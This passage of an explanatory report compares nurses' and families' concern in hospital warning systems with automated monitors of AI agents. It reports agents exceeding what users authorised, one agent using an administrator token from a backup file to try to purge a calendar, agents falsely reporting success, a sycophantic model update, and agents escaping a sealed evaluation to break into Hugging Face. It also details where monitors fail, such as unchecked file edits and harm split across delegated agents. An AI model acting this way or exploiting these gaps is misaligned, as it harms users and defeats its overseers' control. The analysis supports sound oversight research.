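By chance, 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group, and patients are more likely to die in intensive care. The usual-care patients also had slightly more long-term illness. The analysis adjusted for both differences, though perhaps imperfectly. The researchers also excluded patients whose do-not-resuscitate order came before any of the trial's outcomes. If a red icon led staff to discuss such an order sooner, some patients who later died would have been left out of the CONCERN group's figures.

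The trial is still the best evidence that a system based on nurses' concern can save lives. But it covered only two health systems, both strained by the pandemic, and a second trial might well find a smaller effect.

### What a comparison with usual care leaves open

The trial compared CONCERN with no new system, so it can't show whether nurses' concern added anything to vital signs. An icon based on vital signs alone might have worked just as well. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* credits the trial with finding that CONCERN detects deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. But the preprint cites an earlier study for this claim, and the trial didn't display a rival score for comparison.

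Besides installing the software in the CONCERN units, the team met with hospital leaders, trained staff, and distributed posters and pocket cards about the score. Some of the benefit could have come from the extra attention to deteriorating patients. To isolate the contribution of concern, a trial would need another group of units with the same icon and training, but a score calculated from vital signs.

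Some of the signals CONCERN uses may not come from nurses' concern. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who is enthusiastic about the trial, points out that a family member may have rushed to fetch the nurse, or a doctor may have asked for more readings. Charting habits also vary between hospitals, units and nurses. Busy nurses may take vital signs on time but enter them much later, particularly when their patients are very sick, so a system that depends on entry times may be least reliable on the busiest shifts.

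### Do ordinary early warning scores save lives?

We could learn little about concern from CONCERN's result if any reasonable score reduced deaths by a third. The evidence for ordinary scores is weak, even though they are widely used. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* found 20 studies that compared care with and without these scores. The reviewers combined 11 of them and estimated that using either score reduced the odds of death in hospital by 21% (95% interval 6% to 34%), but they rated this evidence as low certainty. Seventeen of the 20 studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score, with no control group, and only one was randomised.

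A more recent American study illustrates the problem with such comparisons. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that began using the Epic Deterioration Index, an automated score that alerts rapid response teams. Deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, a drop of about 24% in the odds of death. The drop was 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so some of the apparent improvement came from a change in the patients. Other changes at the hospitals may account for more of it.

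Torvik and colleagues cite several systematic reviews and two randomised trials that found no clear clinical benefit from early warning scores. One of those reviews warned that scores might harm care if they performed worse than staff expected. *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* (2024) studied a British hospital group that introduced an electronic system ward by ward. Staff used it readily, but patients' outcomes didn't change.

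Accurate alerts can also fail to improve outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of digital tools, describes a randomised trial with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, so they produced few false alarms. But sending them to the nurse manager in real time did not change how many flagged patients died or were transferred.

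So it seems unlikely that just any alert would have matched CONCERN's result. But the trials took place in different hospitals and years, and staff did different things after a warning. CONCERN may also have done better because of how it reached the whole team rather than because of what it predicted.

### Does charting add signal to vital signs?

*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this question. It is by another group, which includes two of CONCERN's developers. The researchers used records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals, of whom 5.4% died or had a cardiac arrest. They tried to predict those outcomes 12 hours ahead from MEWS, from the number of times staff had recorded each kind of observation over the previous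 24 hours, or from both.

| Predictor | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| Charting patterns | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

The charting counts did not include the values of the readings, yet they predicted deterioration about as well as MEWS. Patients who got worse had their blood pressure recorded 35 times on average, compared with 22 times for the others. If 30 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, MEWS would catch about 7 of them, with roughly 50 false alarms. The combined model would catch about 8, with roughly half as many false alarms.

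Part of this improvement may not come from charting, because the comparison put MEWS at a disadvantage. MEWS used its standard points and a fixed cut-off, while the researchers trained the other two models on patients from the same database. The combined model's advantage could therefore come from better weights for the vital signs as well as from the charting. MEWS also used only the latest readings and counted missing ones as normal, whereas the charting counts covered a full day. A fairer test would have included a third model trained on the vital signs alone.

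The counts also may not measure concern. In intensive care, a doctor's orders or the unit's routine may determine how often staff take a reading. A patient already known to be very ill will have more readings whether or not a nurse has a new worry.

The study by Wan and colleagues gives little support to the idea that the timing of checks matters. They grouped patients by how their observations rose and fell over time, and the resulting predictions were no better than chance. They also cite earlier work in which the CONCERN team found no significant improvement from including the time of day. Most of the useful information may lie in how often staff check a patient, at least in data like these.

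### Letting nurses change the score

Danish hospitals tried a more direct method, the Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS), which lets nurses adjust the ordinary NEWS after assessing the patient, by subtracting up to 4 points or adding up to 6. A nurse can therefore move a patient from a score of 3 to an emergency response, or cancel a call to the doctor that the protocol would otherwise require.

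*Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in which eight hospitals used I-EWS for part of a year and NEWS for the rest, in random order. The researchers mainly hoped that I-EWS would let nurses avoid unnecessary measurements without putting patients at risk. They therefore designed the trial to test whether I-EWS was non-inferior, meaning no worse than NEWS by more than a set margin. The margin for deaths within 30 days was 0.5 percentage points, or 5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

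Of the 46,470 patients in the I-EWS group, 4.6% died within 30 days, compared with 4.3% of the 44,494 in the NEWS group. The estimated difference was 0.22 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.48. I-EWS passed because the interval's upper limit, 0.48, is less than 0.5.

The data are compatible with no effect on deaths, but the best single estimate is about one extra death for every 450 patients. Scorings fell from an average of 3.14 to 3.10 per patient per day, which saves one set of measurements per patient every 25 days. That saving is too small to justify even a small risk of extra deaths.

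Mortality was higher with I-EWS among surgical patients, and Nielsen and colleagues advise caution in using it for them. Mortality was also higher in the hospitals that used I-EWS in autumn and winter, which the researchers attribute to the season. The surgical result is surprising because the best evidence that nurses' worry adds signal comes from surgical wards in the Netherlands. But the Dutch nurses' worry could only prompt extra attention, while the Danish nurses could also lower a patient's score and so reduce the attention the patient received. If nurses were good at spotting deterioration but less good at ruling it out, raising scores would help patients and lowering them would do harm. The published average can't separate these effects, and the surgical result could be due to chance.

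Langkjaer and colleagues saw nurses use I-EWS very differently during 180 hours of observation in six hospitals. One surgical nurse raised a score because it was an easy way to tell colleagues and the doctor that she was worried. On a gastroenterology ward, a nurse subtracted 2 points from a chronically ill patient's score, which avoided a call to the doctor that she considered pointless. On some wards, nurses never adjusted scores. One explained that he would be responsible if he lowered a score and the patient got worse before the next check.

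These observations make the trial harder to interpret. On a ward where nobody adjusts the score, I-EWS is the same as NEWS, so such wards shrink the difference between the groups. In most trials this makes a treatment look less effective, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes it easier to conclude that the new treatment is non-inferior. The wards also had their own rules about when nurses could change a score, so the trial tested various local practices rather than a single method.

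### A right to call for help

Hospitals can let a worried person call for help without adding concern to the warning score. The MERIT trial, published in The Lancet in 2005, is the best-known randomised test of a system of this kind. Twelve Australian hospitals introduced a medical emergency team, an early form of rapid response team, and eleven carried on as before. Staff could call the team about specific abnormal signs, or about any patient who seriously worried them.

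The hospitals with teams made far more emergency calls than the others, 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1. But over six months, 5.31 of every 1,000 admissions at the team hospitals involved a cardiac arrest, an unexpected death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, compared with 5.86 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations*, a more recent trial protocol, still describes the evidence that such teams improve outcomes as inconsistent.

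MERIT doesn't show that the "worried" criterion is useless. Every hospital with a medical emergency team used it along with all the other criteria, so the trial can't isolate its effect. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were also the most common outcome, and a team that moves patients there early will increase them. Most importantly, staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care unexpectedly.

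### Martha's Rule

England has extended the right to call for a review to patients and families. Martha Mills died of sepsis at 13 after serious failings in her care, and her parents campaigned for a way to get an urgent second opinion. Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least daily how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, families and staff can also request a rapid review from a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

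The scheme began at 143 pilot sites in 2024 and has since expanded to all acute hospitals. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care announced its extension to all maternity services (*Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). Every emergency department should have it by March 2028, according to Adamou's *Martha's Rule to Expand Across England's A&Es* (2026).

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026:

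| Who called | Calls | Share that related to acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to what NHS England classes as a transfer of care, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment, such as a scan, antibiotics or fluids. Together, these make up about 19% of all calls, including those that weren't about deterioration. Another 3,340 calls were useful because they revealed some other clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication.

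The calls seem unlikely to overwhelm hospitals. There were 1,180 in March 2026, five or six for each hospital site that reported. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so fewer than one in 1,000 leads to a call.

From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the patient's latest early warning score would have triggered a review without the call. It would not have in 1,816 of 2,255 deterioration calls (81%), and 1,248 of those 1,816 still led to a transfer or a change in treatment. When the team arrived, the score was still below the trigger in 77% of the reviews that recorded it.

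This is good evidence that concern brings help to some patients whom the score has not yet flagged. It doesn't mean that scores miss 81% of deteriorating patients, because families have less reason to call once a score has triggered a review and the patient is usually getting attention. The calls therefore concentrate on patients with lower scores.

The counts also suggest that a high score still matters once someone is worried. Calls led to a change in care 82% of the time when the score would have triggered a review and 69% of the time when it wouldn't.

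Counts without a control group can't show whether Martha's Rule saves lives. Some patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later, some would have recovered without it, and nobody knows how many deteriorated without anyone calling. The same reviewing team also decides whether a patient is deteriorating and what to do about it. NHS England urges caution and says it doesn't publish the data for statistical comparisons of escalation methods.

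News coverage has been less careful. The headline of the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* credits the scheme with "hundreds of lives saved", but the article reports 241 "potentially life-saving interventions". NHS England (2026) had counted 524 such interventions by February 2026. This appears to be the same category that reached 574 a month later. Those 574 include 203 referrals to specialists or transfers to specialist wards, and only 200 are listed as transfers to intensive care or a high-dependency unit. A national evaluation, funded by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, will analyse patients' outcomes.

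### Why concern goes unvoiced or unanswered

A right to call helps only if people use it, and nurses have several reasons to hesitate. Wan and colleagues cite research in which nurses struggled to explain or justify a worry based on subtle signs, especially when the vital signs hadn't changed or a prediction model hadn't reached its threshold. A low score can thus count against a nurse's concern. Langkjaer and colleagues note that Danish hospitals had repeatedly taught staff to pay attention to high NEWS scores and had put less emphasis on what nurses learned in other ways.

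On some of the Danish wards, busy nurses left the measurements to nursing students and healthcare assistants, who can record a pulse accurately but often can't interpret it, and so may not recognise that something is wrong. Taking vital signs is also one of the main times a nurse talks to a patient and notices how they look, so a nurse who delegates it may lose the chance to become worried.

Worried nurses still have to decide whether to call a doctor, and the Dutch surgical nurses seldom called one when a patient's vital signs were normal. But staff in the MERIT hospitals also failed to call about plainly abnormal signs, so the difficulty of explaining a hunch can't be the only obstacle.

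Asking people directly may overcome some of their reluctance. In the English data, the daily question about how the patient felt prompted 448 of the 1,854 deterioration calls in which staff had asked it. Of those 448 calls, 80% led to a change in care, compared with 71% of the others. Routine questions can therefore produce useful calls, though this comparison doesn't show what would have happened without the question.

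Even when staff raise a concern, their colleagues may not act on it. Martha's Rule lets staff call in another team when this happens. They used it 1,937 times, and in 1,153 of those cases the reviewing team agreed that the patient was acutely deteriorating. Some may have called without first trying the usual route, but the figures suggest that hospitals were failing to act on many well-founded staff concerns.

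## What do automated monitors of AI agents catch and miss?

How much a person's concern about an AI agent can add depends largely on what the automated monitors miss. Developers use three main kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it sees | When it acts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The text of one action | Before the action | Almost nothing |
| Step classifier | One proposed action and some of the conversation | Before the action | A model call or two, often a few seconds |
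| Whole-run monitor | The trajectory, with or without the agent's reasoning | Usually after the run | A model has to read the entire run |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule blocks or allows any action that matches a pattern, such as a command that deletes files outside the project. Fixed rules rarely block legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a layered security system for agents, tested 50 legitimate actions, such as installing packages and sending email, and the fixed rules blocked none of them. When the system also ran a text classifier on every type of action, it blocked 18 of the 50. The classifier caused 14 of those blocks because it was trained on malicious text rather than agents' actions.

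Rules are also hard for agents to get around. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind a gate that blocked destructive operations, and the gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. One agent tried seven times to purge a calendar, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate blocked each attempt, and the agent described the attempts in its final message. With no gate and only a neutral instruction file, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

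But a rule can block only what its author thought to describe, and many harmful commands look ordinary.

### Classifiers that check each step

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a language model. Anthropic explains that the rules allow actions that can't change the system, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later. The model acts as a classifier and checks every other action before it runs. It first gives a one-word answer, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it looks at the action again and reasons before deciding.

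| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised. The second look lets additional dangerous actions through but removes nearly all the false alarms. Even so, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would be right. The false blocks are tolerable because the agent is told the reason and usually finds another way. It stops for the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

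The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone or something had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore contains no dangerous action that went unnoticed.

Auto mode did far worse on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions that followed. More than a third of all the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier didn't check. Among the 160 actions it did check, it blocked about 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so a block gave essentially no information about whether an action was unsafe. Ji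 and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because ordinary work contains fewer such requests. Anthropic has improved the classifier since then.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a similar system called Auto-review. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't use the network. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or denies the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the second agent approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to proceed, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

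On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It denied at least one action in 96.1% of a harder set of trajectories. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, so it rarely obstructs people. That figure doesn't measure safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

### Models that read the whole run

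A monitor that reads an agent's whole run can notice a pattern that no single step reveals, though usually too late to prevent it. Some also read the reasoning that the agent wrote along the way. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that GPT-4o, by reading the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, could catch it cheating on coding tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone.

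Anthropic's auto mode, by contrast, uses a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's own prose, because that prose could sway the classifier toward a bad decision. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. These findings may differ because an agent's reasoning can reveal deliberate cheating, but can also make an action look authorized when the agent has mistakenly concluded that it has permission.

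*AutoMonitor-Bench*, by Yang and colleagues, is the broadest test of monitors of this kind. Its 3,010 examples come from question answering, code generation and reasoning, so many are single answers rather than long agent runs. Of these, 1,172 cover safety and permission violations, such as insecure code. Another 962 cover sycophancy and bias, where a misleading hint makes a model abandon an answer it got right without the hint. The remaining 876 cover specification gaming, or exploiting a loophole.

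Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open models, mostly ones that cost less than $10 per million words or word fragments of output, since anything dearer would be hard to run on every task. They reported detailed results for four:

| Monitor | Missed | False alarms | Missed when it had to quote evidence | False alarms when it had to quote evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
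| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Across all 22 models, those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (r = −0.54). Asking for evidence also made three of the four models in the table miss less but raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues suggest that the request encourages a monitor to read too much into innocent passages. The trade-off did not hold for the fourth model, Qwen3-14B, which improved on both measures.

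Results also varied by type of misbehaviour. DeepSeek-V3 missed only 1% of safety and permission violations, but it also flagged 47% of their harmless counterparts. Monitors generally flagged sycophancy less often, perhaps because a hint can influence a whole argument without any single sentence showing it. Qwen3-14B missed 49% of sycophancy cases.

These are poor results for a working monitor. The likelihood ratios in the table range from about 1.5 to 2.4, below the 2.6 for carers' worry in Melbourne. If 50 of 10,000 runs were bad, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about 43 of them, along with about 3,600 harmless runs.

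Current monitors are probably better than this. The four models were small or already ageing when the benchmark appeared, and other models, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, struck a better balance. The test is also unusually likely to produce false alarms, because many of the harmless answers respond to requests that contain a misleading hint or an invitation to cheat, and a monitor may react to the request rather than the answer.

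Monitors that read whole runs also have trouble with agents that wrongly report success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a simple statistical detector that learns which words go with false claims. Each flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious. The detector caught 72% of the false successes and the judge caught 13%, compared with 10% expected from flagging runs at random. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest one tested, and it read the runs without the agent's closing message. Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, so a person would still have to check them.

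### How many flags do people confirm?

Developers publish more about how often their monitors raise flags than about how often the flags are right. OpenAI's internal monitor raised roughly 1,000 alerts, fewer than one for every 10,000 runs, which is few enough to review. But staff provoked many of the alerts on purpose, so they don't show how accurate the monitor is in normal use.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, examines what AI companies disclose about after-the-fact monitoring and identifies only two that have published anything, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every run that employees had flagged independently, so the employees' concern led to no case that the monitor had missed. GovAI argues that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. Anthropic reports how often its monitors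 flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those flags reach a human reviewer, and later filters may discard some of them.

The closest figure to a confirmation rate comes from code review. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that comments on more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss more errors.

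Programmers may change code without confirming that a reviewer's comment was right, and they may ignore comments that are correct. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, an OpenAI researcher recalled dismissing a comment, then discovering after an hour of close study that the reviewer was correct. The share of comments confirmed as correct therefore depends on how long people are willing to spend checking them.

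Counts of blocked actions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. False alarms could therefore account for most of Gusto's figure.

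People stop reading flags when too few of them are right. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how AI-generated reports of security flaws overwhelmed the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The share of reports that were real fell below 5%, and the project permanently closed its scheme for paying people who reported flaws.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Monitors miss some unsafe actions because their developers didn't design them to look for those actions. Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had examples from its own testing. The developers also assumed that dangerous actions would go through the command line. Ji and colleagues found that when an expected command was unavailable, agents often edited the files directly, which auto mode doesn't check. In tasks that involved cleaning up old files and records,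 auto mode missed 92.9% of the unsafe actions.

Training a monitor on examples of one kind of misbehaviour mainly helps it catch that kind. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to 0%. The same training raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code to 86%. Even a version trained on their full set of 153,581 examples missed 70% of cases of a kind of specification gaming that the set didn't cover, compared with 49% before training.

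Once someone has identified this kind of gap, a better monitor can close it. For example, Anthropic could send file edits to the classifier, though every edit would then take longer. A more capable general model, given broad instructions instead of a list, might recognise some new behaviour by itself. But the first example often has to come from someone who noticed that the result was wrong.

### Context that the monitor doesn't have

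A monitor can also fail because the decisive fact isn't in anything it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard pair of commands. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what `make clean` deletes. In one project it deletes only the old build files, and in another it deletes the source code and its entire history. A classifier that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two cases apart.

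Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly destroys a file. Each has a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They compared existing systems with their own, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, has a language model review the changes, and undoes them if the model flags a problem. They also used SABER, a set of 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-sounding request carelessly does damage.

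| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-tool tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The twins work like the matched pairs in ExpertTest, so stricter judgement can't separate them without information from outside the monitor's view. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper's model the full conversation but not the effects of the command, harm fell to 17.6%, and the model blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Having a model predict the effects reduced harm further but left the false-block rate unchanged. Observing the actual effects cut that rate to 1.0%.

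So better monitors can avoid many misses that look like failures of judgement, if the missing fact is somewhere on the computer. Anthropic has taken a similar approach with auto mode, whose classifier now has information on whether a code repository is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After these and related changes, the classifier's miss rate on attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

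Other relevant facts are known only to the user. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may or may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A more intelligent monitor might infer the user's wishes correctly more often, but sometimes the conversation doesn't show what the user wants, and the user would have to clarify.

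Automated monitors can also miss consequences outside the developer's systems. Caper blocks network access and records the attempt because it can't recall a message after it is sent. If an agent is allowed to send a message, the recipient may be the only person who can see that it did harm.

### Harm spread over many steps or agents

A classifier that checks one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. Auto-review also checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so in OpenAI's illustration it did not check 93% of the actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent could do damage inside the sandbox without triggering a review, and recommend using other monitoring alongside Auto-review.

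Delegation can hide a problem too. In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user. If the first agent has exceeded its authority, a monitor that watches only the second can miss this, because the second is only following its instructions. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when an agent delegates work and again when the results come back. The later check covers everything the second agent did.

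A monitor that reads an agent's whole run should catch more of these cases, and one that reads the records of several agents together should catch even more. It is unclear how many more, because these benchmarks mostly test one agent or one answer at a time. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no monitor that has all the records. Someone who receives a hundred unremarkable messages from a hundred agents could notice the problem before any of the agents' operators do.

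### Errors that the monitor and the agent share

A monitor built on the same model as the agent, or a similar one, may repeat the agent's mistake. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace people in code review, but accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. The paper recommends having several different models review each change and requiring them to agree.

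However, AI agents can agree and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents examined a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the internet. All of them endorsed the claim, including some that had been explicitly told to find fault with it. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

In this case the models raised a false alarm, but they could also agree that a dangerous change is safe. Eighty opinions are little better evidence than one if they are all wrong for the same reason. Monitors from different developers should help to the extent that their errors differ. Evidence that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as a test result or a record of which files changed, is a more dependable remedy. Both people and software can supply such evidence, so shared errors alone aren't a reason to rely on human concern.

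### Coverage, speed and consistency

Automated monitors can check far more runs than people can read and can keep up with agents as they work. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the model behind Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to judge a command, isolating the command added about half a second, and the whole service cost about two cents per task.

An automated monitor's catch rate also doesn't fall over a long session. In an experiment described in Anthropic's August 2026 report, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

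The drawback of consistency is that a monitor with a blind spot will miss the same thing in every run. People add signal if they notice the cases the monitor misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers rejected 6 of those, or 5%. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts in general, and most prompts are harmless. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but on these numbers a tester's rejection added little or no signal beyond the classifier.

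However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose by clicking "approve". The experiment measured only whether people stop a command when a prompt interrupts them, not whether they would feel that something was wrong.

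## Have people noticed AI misbehaviour that automated checks missed?

At least once, people noticed misbehaviour that automated checks missed, and OpenAI has described the case in unusual detail. In April 2025, some of its expert testers thought a new version of the model behind ChatGPT "felt" slightly off. The automated evaluations looked good, so OpenAI released the update, then began to withdraw it four days later.

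The agent incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. Staff and software both detected some early signs, but the clearest warnings from each led to little action.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI checked an update to GPT-4o before launch. Automated evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat. Safety evaluations tested mostly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and looked at their ratings and how they used it. Experts also spent a lot of time talking to the model, in sessions OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", partly to catch problems that the other checks might miss.

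The fault in the April update was sycophancy. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The experts didn't identify it either. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said only that the behaviour felt slightly off.

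OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these remarks alone. It launched the update because users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and now says this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

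The A/B test probably misled OpenAI because it shared a weakness with the model's training. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test also relied partly on such ratings, and a model trained to please raters will tend to do well on them even if it has become worse in other ways. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

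The A/B results were also human reactions, from users who liked the model, so this wasn't simply a case of people outperforming a machine. The testers' job was to judge the model's behaviour against OpenAI's published principles rather than to say whether an answer pleased them, which may be why they noticed something the users didn't.

This is a real example of concern adding signal, but it provides little evidence about how reliable such concern is. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were uneasy, or whether testers had said similar things about earlier updates that turned out fine. If a tester feels that every new version is slightly off, that feeling can't help identify the bad ones. The testers also had a much easier task than most people who watch AI agents. They were experts with time to try many conversations with a chatbot before its release, while someone supervising an agent may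 have a few seconds to decide about a command.

OpenAI then changed its launch process. It now treats deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, and it has committed to blocking launches based on "qualitative signals" even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and it began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch evaluations. Those tests should reduce the need for testers to notice sycophancy themselves, though they won't help with faults that nobody has identified yet. Similarly, a question about blood thinners on an admission form would replace part of what a physician adds to a bleeding score.

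### When users complain and the evaluations look normal

A few months later, users of Claude noticed a problem that Anthropic's evaluations had missed. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic traced weeks of worse answers to three bugs in the systems that run the model. Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

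These bugs made Claude less competent rather than badly behaved, but the case shows a problem with relying on users' concern about any widely used system. Some users are always unhappy, so a single complaint was weak evidence. The useful signal was the rise in complaints, which no individual user could see.

Anthropic also hopes to learn from its employees. In a risk report, it lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" alongside automatic monitoring of Claude Code. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed that model for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, and the most concerning behaviours appeared only in the monitored use that followed. This is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after testing, but it doesn't show whether people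 or software noticed the behaviours.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.)

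OpenAI's technical report gives the following sequence of events, with all dates in 2026:

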